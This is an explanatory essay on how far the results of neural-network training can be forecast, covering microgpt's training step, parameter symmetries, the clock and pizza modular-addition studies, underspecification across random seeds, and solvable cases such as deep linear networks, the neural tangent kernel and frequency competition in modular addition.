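# Predicting which internal parameters training will change, and to what effect

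## What the developer specifies and what the algorithm changes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by combining it with a large store of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has hundreds of billions of them. The developer writes an *objective*, a formula that scores the network's outputs, and leaves a *learning algorithm* to set the parameters by changing them a little at a time so that the score improves. How much of the result the developer can predict is an open research problem. Someone who could forecast the outcome of training could catch an unwanted behaviour before paying for the run that produces it.

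### One training step

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) implements a complete language model and its training in 200 lines of Python. The model is trained on about 32,000 first names to predict each next letter. Language models process text in units called *tokens*. The 27 tokens here are the 26 letters and a marker placed at both ends of each name. Before training, the script sets each of the model's 4,192 parameters to a small random number. These starting values are the *initialisation*.

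Suppose the first name drawn is "emma". With its markers, the name gives the network five tokens to predict: the e, the first m, the second m, the a, and the closing marker. For each, the network computes a probability for all 27 tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are *activations*, which are specific to one input, unlike the parameters, which persist from one input to the next. If the network gave the correct token probability p, the score for that prediction is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average score over the five predictions is the *loss* (specifically, the cross-entropy loss), and lower is better. A network that gives all 27 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 3.3.

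The algorithm then computes the *gradient*, which measures how much nudging each parameter would change the loss. Karpathy illustrates it with the formula L = ab + a, where a is 2 and b is 3. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4. The gradient for b is 2. *Backpropagation* computes all 4,192 gradients in one pass by working backwards from the loss through every operation that led to it.

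The *optimiser* then moves each parameter against its gradient. In the simplest version, gradient descent, the rule is

new value = old value − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Karpathy uses a refinement called Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, and scales the step by them. Relatives of Adam with the same adaptive steps are also the usual choice for large language models, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The script repeats the cycle 1,000 times, one name per step, and the loss falls to about 2.37. That corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of one in eleven, up from one in 27. The trained model then produces names like "karai" and "vialan".

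Some effects of this first step can be predicted from the code. The network begins by looking up a row of 16 numbers for the current token and another for its position in the name. "emma" uses four of the 27 token rows and five of the 16 position rows. The other rows play no part in the calculation, so their gradients are exactly zero and their 544 parameters will not change. Nearly all the rest will change by almost exactly 0.01, because on its first step Adam divides each gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. These predictions don't cover what the parameters will be doing a thousand steps later.

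Large models are trained with the same loop. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Training raises the probability the model gives to "jumps" after the first four words, out of some 32,000 possible tokens. The first long run, on broad data, is *pretraining*. *Supervised fine-tuning* is a shorter run afterwards on example answers. It has the same objective, and the tutorial calls it "no different from pre-training", but it starts from a network that already works, so a forecaster can examine trained parameters beforehand rather than only random numbers.

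In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The forecaster cannot inspect the training text beforehand, because the model writes it during training, and what the model writes depends on the parameters that training is changing.

### Names for matrices, none for numbers

In Karpathy's code, one grid of 256 parameters is labelled `layer0.attn_wq`. It belongs to *attention*, the mechanism through which the calculation for one token draws on earlier tokens. The grid turns the current token's activations into a "query", which the network compares with a "key" for each earlier token. Karpathy, who wrote the program, says only that at the second m of "emma" the network "might learn" a query for recent vowels. The label identifies where the 256 numbers enter the calculation, but not what they will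 contribute to it. The training loop doesn't specify their contribution either. In the excerpt from Karpathy's larger program nanoGPT in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the loop computes the loss, clears the old gradients, computes new ones and applies the update, with no mention of vowels, grammar or facts.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have worried since the early 1960s about how such a loop could produce anything useful. A chess program makes an enormous number of internal decisions before it wins or loses, and credit for the result somehow has to reach the decisions responsible for it. Researchers called this the *credit assignment* problem. The gradient is one answer, since it gives every parameter its own share of the change in the score. But each share is accurate only for a tiny change to that parameter, with all the others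 held fixed. The shares change after each step, which is why nobody can predict how training will end from how it begins.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed what this procedure does with *hidden units*, the parts of a network between input and output. The developer knows what the output should be but has no such target for the hidden units, because their states "are not specified by the task". One of the paper's networks learned the relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. It had a separate input unit for each of 24 people and each of 12 relationships. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to name Colin's aunts. After training on 100 of the 104 facts about these relationships, it got the remaining four right.

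They then examined the six hidden units that received the person's identity. After training, one unit distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not contain this information, and nobody had assigned the units these roles. The researchers inferred the roles from the trained weights. To make the weights easier to interpret, they had shrunk every weight slightly after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large.

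Two hidden units with identical connections would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training, so Rumelhart and colleagues began with small random weights "to break symmetry". Chance therefore determined which of the six units came to represent generation. Someone might have predicted from the task that the network would need to represent generations somewhere, but not that unit 2 would do it.

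In larger networks, the roles often don't correspond to single units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual units respond to several unrelated things, that attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) do the same, and that some representations seem to span several layers. The parts that the programmer named may therefore be the wrong ones to analyze.

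### Four ingredients, all of them in the open

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) divides a training run into four ingredients.

| Ingredient | What the developer fixes | In *microgpt* |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The sequence of operations, with blanks for the parameters | One layer, four attention heads, 4,192 blanks |
| Data | The examples | About 32,000 names |
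| Task | The objective | Average of −log p over the next tokens |
| Learning rule | The update formula, its settings and the initialisation | Adam, a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and declines, small random starting values |

They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. On their account, the obstacle to a theory is complexity. The ingredients interact nonlinearly, the best change to each parameter depends on the others, and the data have a structure that nobody has described simply.

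Karpathy's published code fixes its random seed at 42, so anyone who runs it unchanged on the same names should end up with the same 4,192 parameter values. In that sense the outcome is certain. But except for a few small networks that theorists can solve on paper, the only known way to get those values is to do the training. A forecast has to come from something that takes less computation than the full run, or is at least available earlier.

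Simon and colleagues are optimistic about such shortcuts, but not for individual weights. They write that a theory tracking single parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless", and they expect more from theories of aggregates, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Their best example is the scaling law: within a family of networks, the final loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters. Developers can fit the curve to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of large ones, though researchers do not yet have a theory that reliably derives its slope from the data and the architecture. Because the loss is an average over many predictions, developers cannot tell from even a forecast accurate to the second decimal which facts or habits the model has learned.

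### "Grown", "found", "not designed"

Many people who work on or worry about AI describe the same situation in other terms. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, as saying that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and that the mechanisms emerge from these. Sharkey and colleagues write that AI capabilities "are not designed by humans", who need only design the training process. Holly Elmore writes in *AI is found, not designed* that engineers craft "the process to find AI minds".

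Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this idea in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online companion, describes the code that AI researchers write as perfectly readable, but this code is "the automated machinery for tweaking trillions of numbers trillions of times", not the AI itself. Experts can therefore know a lot about how an AI is grown but very little about the AI that results. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers who don't understand a system are less able to shape how it will behave.

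Simon and colleagues would dispute little of this on the facts, but some of the imagery is misleading. Elmore speaks of "a huge search of all of the possible configurations", and Yudkowsky and Soares of an optimiser that works "by trial and error". A training run tries almost none of the possible configurations. It follows one path from its starting point, computing a direction at every step (Elmore goes on to describe something close to this). It need not end at the best configuration or even at a local minimum of the loss. For example, *microgpt* stops after 1,000 steps because Karpathy set that number.

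The main disagreement is about what this implies for prediction. Amodei calls the exact structure that emerges "unpredictable", but also allows that the gardener's choices determine roughly where the plant will grow. A mechanism may be predictable even if nobody designed it, just as farmers can forecast harvests without having designed wheat. How precise a forecast can be depends heavily on what is being forecast, and has to be determined case by case.

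### Three different forecasts

A claim that training is predictable, or that it isn't, can be about the numbers, the parts or the behaviour.

A forecast of *which parameters will change* is the easiest kind to score, because anyone with the weights from before and after training can subtract one set from the other. The forecaster has to commit beforehand to a list of parameters and a threshold for what counts as a change. An optimiser like Adam shifts nearly every parameter a little, so without a threshold, a forecast that most parameters will change would be correct but useless. The forecast succeeds if the listed parameters overlap with the largest actual changes far more than a random list of the same length would, and more than a list chosen by any obvious rule of thumb.

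Subtracting the old weights from the new ones does not show *which parts will produce the new behaviour*. A weight can change a good deal without consequence, and a component whose own weights hardly changed can take on a new function because earlier components now pass it different activations. The forecaster therefore names a unit, an attention head, a layer or some combination of them. The test, after training, is to switch the named part off or restore its old weights. The new behaviour should disappear while the model's other abilities survive, and doing the same to other parts of similar size should not have that effect. These methods make errors, so a correct forecast may sometimes fail the test.

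A forecast of *how behaviour will change* states what the trained model will do on inputs it has not trained on, and can be made without examining the network's internals. It is preferably a number, such as the share of a set of requests that the model will refuse, so that its error is the difference between the predicted and observed values. Forecasting is fairly easy for inputs of the same kind as the training data (*in-domain*), but the surprises that worry safety researchers come mostly on other kinds of input (*out-of-domain*). A forecast counts as successful only if it is more accurate than both predicting no change and predicting that the model will do more of whatever the training rewarded.

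Simon and colleagues suggest that researchers can study deep learning as physics, biology or psychology. The three forecasts match these levels loosely, because Simon and colleagues expect a physics of deep learning to describe aggregates rather than list particular weights.

A correct prediction at one level doesn't guarantee a correct prediction at another. Swapping two of the trained family-tree network's six units, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, moves about seventy stored numbers but changes none of the network's answers. A forecaster could therefore have predicted its answers to the four unseen facts perfectly while getting the weights and the units wrong. Conversely, 544 parameters are certain not to change in the first step of *microgpt*, but knowing this doesn't help predict which names the model will invent.

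## What the objective settles by itself: a worked example

A network with four parameters is small enough to train by hand. It has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight w and the result by a second weight a, and the network adds the two results:

f(x) = a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x

The training data consist of one example, x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose the network starts with w₁ = 0.6, a₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.2. Its output is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32, which is 0.68 too low. The gradient for each weight is the error, −0.68, times the other weight in the same unit.

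| Parameter | Start | Gradient at the start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.6 | −0.68 × 0.5 = −0.34 | 0.994 |
| a₁ | 0.5 | −0.68 × 0.6 = −0.408 | 0.937 |
| w₂ | 0.1 | −0.68 × 0.2 = −0.136 | 0.235 |
| a₂ | 0.2 | −0.68 × 0.1 = −0.068 | 0.292 |

The last column comes from a calculation below. All four gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises all four weights, a₁ the most and a₂ the least. If the two units swap starting values, their gradients swap too, and unit 2's weights become the ones that move most. The objective, the data and the learning rule haven't changed, so these alone don't determine which weights move most.

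The loss is zero whenever a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1. Unit 1 can contribute everything and unit 2 nothing, or each can contribute half, or unit 1 can contribute 5 and unit 2 −4. Within a unit, weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 100 and 0.01. All these networks compute f(x) = x on every input, not just the training example. In this case the objective completely determines the trained network's behaviour, but not the individual weights or how much each unit contributes.

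### What the start adds

The starting values determine how much each unit contributes to the output. This is easiest to calculate for *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If r is the remaining shortfall, 1 − f(1), then in each unit w rises at the rate r × a, and a rises at the rate r × w.

The quantity a² − w² therefore changes at the rate 2a(rw) − 2w(ra) = 0, so it stays constant throughout training. Adding and subtracting the two rates shows that the sum a + w grows at the rate r(a + w) and the difference a − w shrinks at the rate r(a − w). Since r is the same for both units, training multiplies both sums by the same factor G and divides both differences by G.

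A unit's contribution aw equals ((a + w)² − (a − w)²)/4. Unit 1 starts with a sum of 1.1 and a difference of −0.1, and unit 2 with 0.3 and 0.1. Training ends when the contributions add up to 1:

(1.21G² − 0.01/G²)/4 + (0.09G² − 0.01/G²)/4 = 1

The solution is G² ≈ 3.082, so the final contributions are 0.931 for unit 1 and 0.069 for unit 2. As a check, a₁² − w₁² starts at 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 and ends at 0.878 − 0.988 = −0.11.

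The final split is close to the ratio of the squared starting sums, 1.21 to 0.09. A unit's starting contribution can be a worse predictor. If unit 2 had started with w₂ = 0.5 and a₂ = −0.2, its sum would still have been 0.3, but it would have contributed −0.1 to the output, and training would have changed that to about +0.03.

Real training takes finite steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020), which derives constants of this kind from a network's symmetries, notes that gradient descent matches gradient flow exactly only as the step size goes to zero. For two-layer linear networks, *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) bounds the resulting drift in these constants by the square of the learning rate. In this example, the two sums still grow by a common factor at every step, and with any reasonable learning rate the split stays within 0.001 of the figures above.

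Changing the update rule matters a lot more. A rule that used only the sign of each gradient at every step, as Adam does on its first step, would raise all four weights by 0.33 and end with contributions of 0.77 and 0.23, so a forecaster needs to know the update rule as well as the starting values.

The gradient-flow forecast is exact because the starting parameters restrict training to one path. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) lists all the independent quantities that stay constant under gradient flow for a slightly larger linear network. For the network here, they are a₁² − w₁², a₂² − w₂² and a₁a₂ − w₁w₂. With these three quantities fixed, the four parameters can move only along a single curve, and training follows it until it reaches a perfect solution.

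Larger networks have such constants too, but far too few of them. Nguyen and Montúfar extend the complete list to attention with several heads. In each of the four heads of *microgpt*, the query and key grids together hold 128 parameters. The corresponding law would fix only ten combinations of these under gradient flow, which Karpathy didn't use. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that the constants researchers commonly report for simpler networks, namely linear ones and shallow ones of a common nonlinear kind, are the only independent ones.

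### Swapping and rescaling

In almost every network, the units of a hidden layer can be reordered without changing the outputs, as in the earlier swap of two units in the family-tree network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other parameter changes that leave a network's outputs the same. The family-tree network's six units can be ordered in 720 ways, and a layer of 100 units in about 10¹⁵⁸.

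Rescaling weights can also leave a network's outputs unchanged. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it has no effect on the network's outputs. Attention allows even more changes of this kind, because a head uses its queries and keys only through their products. A programmer can multiply the query grid by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key grid. A head that looks for recent vowels could therefore store that query as infinitely many different sets of numbers.

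If two settings of the parameters produce the same outputs, any objective calculated from outputs alone gives them the same score, so it can't single out either one as the best. Doing that requires adding terms that score the parameters themselves.

Knowing a network's outputs for every possible input sometimes leaves little freedom in its parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that for networks whose units apply the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the outputs determine the parameters under certain conditions, except that units can be reordered and signs flipped. ReLU networks can have more freedom. For example, many different weights can make a ReLU unit output zero for every input.

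### Whether relabelling matters

One could object that relabelled solutions are the same solution, since it doesn't matter to someone deploying a model whether unit 1 or unit 2 performs a given function.

The objection is right for forecasts of behaviour. Networks that differ only by reordering and rescaling produce the same output for every input, so a forecaster can treat them as one network without losing accuracy.

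Leaving the units unnamed only partly fixes forecasts of how much each will contribute. "One unit will contribute about 93% of the output" remains true if the units swap places, although "unit 1 will" does not. But a linear network can also divide the output differently and still compute the same function. The 0.93/0.07 and 0.77/0.23 networks do this, and switching off the larger unit would leave an output of 0.07 in the first and 0.23 in the second. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the split correctly.

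*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses the same gap in two-layer linear networks generally. It finds that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, and different functions with similar ones. The choice narrows if the network must also tolerate random disturbances to its parameters. In the two-unit network, for example, adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.01 that is then multiplied by 100 doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to one of two weights of 1 changes it by 1%. Requiring this tolerance rules out lopsided solutions, but it doesn't determine which unit comes first.

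The objection does not help forecast which parameters will change, because swapping the two units' starting values changes which parameters move most. A forecaster therefore needs to know the starting values. This is less of an obstacle in fine-tuning, where the units already have roles that the forecaster can look up.

### Clock and pizza

In 2023, it seemed that networks with the same objective and the same perfect score could use entirely different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on *modular addition*. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, the network had to output their sum, counting from 0 again after 58, as the hours on a clock start again after 12.

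Many of the trained networks placed the numbers around a circle, with n at the angle θn, where θ is 360°/59 times a whole number k. A network could then add the angles for a and b and read off the result. Other researchers had already described this "clock" algorithm. It requires multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do.

Zhong and colleagues found what they took to be a second method in networks with attention fixed to a constant. These averaged the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Because the regions around these lines look like slices, they called this the "pizza" algorithm. The scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer c differ by one factor:

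clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet and are hard to distinguish. Networks compensated by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% when intact. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores the network produced from each single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

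Architecture strongly affected whether a network learned a clock or a pizza. The researchers added a setting that blended constant attention with ordinary attention. Raising the share of ordinary attention changed the result from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed a larger share for this to happen. A forecaster could often have used the architecture, but not the objective, to predict which of the two would appear. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular representations. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or other curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis.

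Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single scheme. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the candidate the sets have in common. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

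*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examines two of the original trained networks, one of each supposed kind. In both, the numbers entering the hidden units formed a flat disc, the pizza shape, and two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The two architectures were also almost indistinguishable by this measure across hundreds of newly trained networks. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A different architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first, did learn another shape, a torus (the surface of a ring).

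The later evidence is stronger on this point, since it comes from many more networks and includes the original ones. The two kinds of network still differ, though. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. Their main pizza network scored 0.17 and their main clock network 0.85. Whether the objective settles the method therefore depends on how finely one describes the method. The broad scheme recurred in every architecture that McCracken and colleagues studied, while the shape inside the network varied with the architecture. At the finest level, the result depends on the starting weights, as in the two-unit network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of k on which each hidden unit settles depends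 on that unit's random starting weights.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Modular addition has only 3,481 possible inputs here, so a network that gets them all right has no others to get wrong. Most tasks have inputs beyond those tested, and a network can still fail on them. Zhao and colleagues distinguish parameter changes that preserve the outputs on every input from changes that preserve them only on particular data. The relabelling objection covers only the first kind.

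Changing the two-unit network slightly shows the difference. If each unit receives its own input, so that f = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂, and the network is trained on one example in which x₁ and x₂ are both 1, every number in the earlier calculation stays the same. The trained network now computes 0.93x₁ + 0.07x₂, or 0.07x₁ + 0.93x₂ if the units' starting values are swapped. Both versions are perfect on any test in which the two inputs are equal, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, one outputs 0.93 and the other 0.07.

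*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Its simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same early curve as a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on where it starts.

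They looked for the same thing in practical systems by training models repeatedly and changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

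The language models in the study differed greatly in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, a difference that would matter more to developers. The researchers trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, starting from five separately pretrained copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. All 100 matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model judged a sentence about, say, a doctor to be closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these judgments and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. The ordinary test scores did not reveal this variation.

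D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model does well on its training data by learning the wrong thing. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every model trained on such photographs should have the same flaw, so someone who inspects the data closely enough can predict it. When a flaw varies with the random seed, inspecting the data does not show how it will turn out in the next run.

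These models are small and old by current standards, and increasing scale had mixed effects on the variation between runs. A larger image classifier, pretrained on far more photographs, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. How much the runs differ also depends on the behaviour. Pixelation cut the average accuracy of the 50 ResNets from 75.9% to 19.7%, and predicting that lower average for each copy would typically have been wrong by only two or three percentage points. The average would have been a much poorer guide to the next model's reliance on gender stereotypes, where correlations ran from 0.3 to 0.7.

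## Small networks whose learned solution can be predicted

The two-unit network had one training example, and its outcome followed from its starting weights and update rule. Theorists can make similar predictions for some networks trained on many examples if they also know the data.

### Strong relationships first

A *deep linear network* multiplies its inputs by one grid of weights after another, with no nonlinear step in between. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of training for such networks under gradient flow. They first split the data into independent relationships, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. Each relationship pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much the two vary together. If u is the amount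 of a relationship that the network has learned so far, u grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

with time in units set by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, and it stops when u reaches s.

Suppose the data contain two relationships with strengths 4 and 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The network learns half of the strong one after 1.04 units of time and half of the weak one after 3.45. When it has learned 99% of the strong one, it has learned only about 2% of the weak one. A forecaster who knows the data can therefore work out what the network will not have learned if training stops early. If the data contain 30 relationships and the hidden layer has only ten units, the network ends up with only the ten strongest, however long it trains, because every other combination is unstable.

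The formula is exact only under gradient flow with a squared-error loss, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights arranged so that the relationships don't interfere with one another. Real networks don't start with weights arranged this way, but small random weights come close. In simulations on 32 items with 1,000 features each, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a network with tanh units. They warn that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

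The forecast covers the function and the order of learning. It doesn't say which hidden units will carry a relationship.

### Networks so wide that the weights hardly move

A second solvable case is a very wide network. Suppose a hidden layer has n units with weights of about 1, and the network divides their summed output by √n to keep it from growing with the width. Training can then change the output by 1 while moving each weight by only about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred units and 0.001 for a million.

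Because the weights hardly move, the gradients hardly change either, and the network's output is close to

starting output + the sum, over all weights, of (change in the weight × starting gradient of the output)

This expression is linear in the weights, so training on squared error with small steps becomes a form of linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. For each pair of inputs, the forecaster multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The resulting number measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. The table of these numbers is the *neural tangent kernel*, which the forecaster can use to calculate the trained network's output on a new input without training the network. The same solution gives the change in every weight.

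Theorists call this regime *lazy*, and the opposite one, in which the weights reorganise, *rich*. A network of ordinary width can be in either. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match the output of one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely moved even though the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew much larger and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units.

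A lazy network can be solved exactly, but its activations stay almost as they were at the start of training, so it doesn't develop new internal features as the family-tree network did. Simon and colleagues report that this is why lazy theories often overestimate how much data real networks need. They also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to lazy, which would make it easier to forecast than pretraining.

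### Alternating Gradient Flows

Very small starting weights push a network into the rich regime, where its loss often stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of these drops in networks with one hidden layer.

1. Every hidden unit starts *dormant*, with weights so small that it adds almost nothing to the output. Training turns each unit towards a direction in which it would be most useful. The measure of usefulness, the *utility*, is the average over the training inputs of the unit's output times the network's remaining error. It is high if scaling the unit up would remove a lot of error.
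2. A dormant unit's direction changes much faster than its size. Its size grows at a rate that depends on its utility, so a unit that found a useful direction early, or started large, reaches full size first. The loss then drops.
3. The active units adjust together until they can't reduce the error any further.
4. The error that is left gives every dormant unit a new utility, and the cycle repeats.

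In a linear network, the most useful direction is always the strongest relationship not yet learned, so the procedure learns relationships in the same order that Saxe and colleagues' formula predicts. Kunin and colleagues prove that, for one especially simple kind of linear network, the procedure converges to gradient flow as the starting weights shrink towards zero. They rely on simulations and partial derivations for the other networks.

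They also apply the procedure to modular addition, the task from the clock and pizza networks. Their network receives the number 0 as a list of 20 values, and the number a as the same list rotated by a places. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that gives its size. The theory predicts that the network will learn the waves (its *Fourier features*) in decreasing order of coefficient.

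Kunin and colleagues tested this with a list made of three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, 1.56 after the network learns the first wave, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. The trained network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a simulation of the procedure closely matched the course of training. The theory also gives a minimum wait before each drop in loss. For dormant units of a given size, halving a wave's coefficient multiplies this minimum by eight.

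Most studies of modular addition instead give each number its own input, so a number is represented by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This list contains every frequency in equal measure, so the coefficients can't determine which frequency training favors, and the difference has to come from the starting weights.

### Addition modulo 23

He and colleagues studied this version of the task with numbers from 0 to 22 and a network with 512 hidden units. Each unit has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer, so the network has 23,552 parameters in all. A unit adds its input weights for the two numbers, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by its output weights. In the main experiment, they trained the network on all 529 pairs.

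Any list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, each with its own frequency, magnitude and *phase*, the angle at which the wave starts. Before training, a unit's weights were random and contained all 11 frequencies. After training, each unit's input and output weights shared a single frequency, and the output phase was twice the input phase.

The phase doubles because multiplying a wave in x by the same wave in y produces a wave in x + y with twice the phase, and the output weights have to match it. Part of ReLU's effect resembles squaring, which produces such products. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring after training, the network still got every sum right, but with cubing, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of chance.

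A single unit scores the answers badly. The 512 units together cover all 11 frequencies, and their phases are evenly spread, so most of the errors cancel. In the idealised calculation, the correct answer gets the highest score, and the only other peaks, at 2x and 2y, are half as high.

A unit's frequency, phase and two magnitudes determine all 46 of its weights, so predicting these four numbers is enough to predict the weights, though the frequency is the hardest of the four to predict.

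### A race between two frequencies

While all the weights are small, the units don't affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. Each frequency has an input magnitude a, an output magnitude b and a *misalignment* D, the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. With the constants absorbed into the units of time and size, and with squaring in place of ReLU, He and colleagues' equations are

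rate of change of a = 2ab cos D

rate of change of b = a² cos D

rate of change of D = −(4b + a²/b) sin D

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases imply a plus.) Larger magnitudes grow faster and shrink the misalignment faster. A smaller misalignment speeds up growth, so a small early lead can become very large.

Suppose that frequency 4 in one unit starts with both magnitudes at 1.0 and a misalignment of 60°, and frequency 9 in the same unit starts with both at 1.2 and a misalignment of 120°. Solving the equations gives the following output magnitudes.

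| Time | Frequency 4: magnitude | Frequency 4: misalignment | Frequency 9: magnitude | Frequency 9: misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60° | 1.20 | 120° |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 21° | 1.21 | 56° |
| 0.4 | 1.91 | 4° | 1.60 | 15° |
| 0.6 | 6.70 | 0.1° | 3.40 | 1° |

Frequency 9 starts 20% larger than frequency 4 but loses because it starts at 120°. The cosine is negative above 90°, so frequency 9's magnitude first shrinks to 1.17, and by the time it recovers, frequency 4 has caught up. In these equations, frequency 4 grows without limit as the time approaches 0.675, while frequency 9 would take until 0.750. A real unit stops following the equations before then because its output is no longer small, but if the weights started small enough, the winner is already far ahead. To win from 120°, frequency 9 would need to start about a third larger than frequency 4.

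He et al. summarise their result as a rule that the frequency with the largest starting magnitudes and the smallest misalignment wins. This rule identifies the winner when one frequency has both. Otherwise, as here, the forecaster has to solve the equations. They prove their result only for the case where all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, in which the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability.

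### How often such forecasts are right

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tested a similar set of simplified equations unit by unit. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on addition modulo 7, which has only three frequencies, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations gave the same frequency for 93% of these. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the equations capture what determines which frequency becomes dominant, but the 93% leaves out the other half of the units. The forecast also saved little work, since Wang and colleagues had to step the simplified equations through training too.

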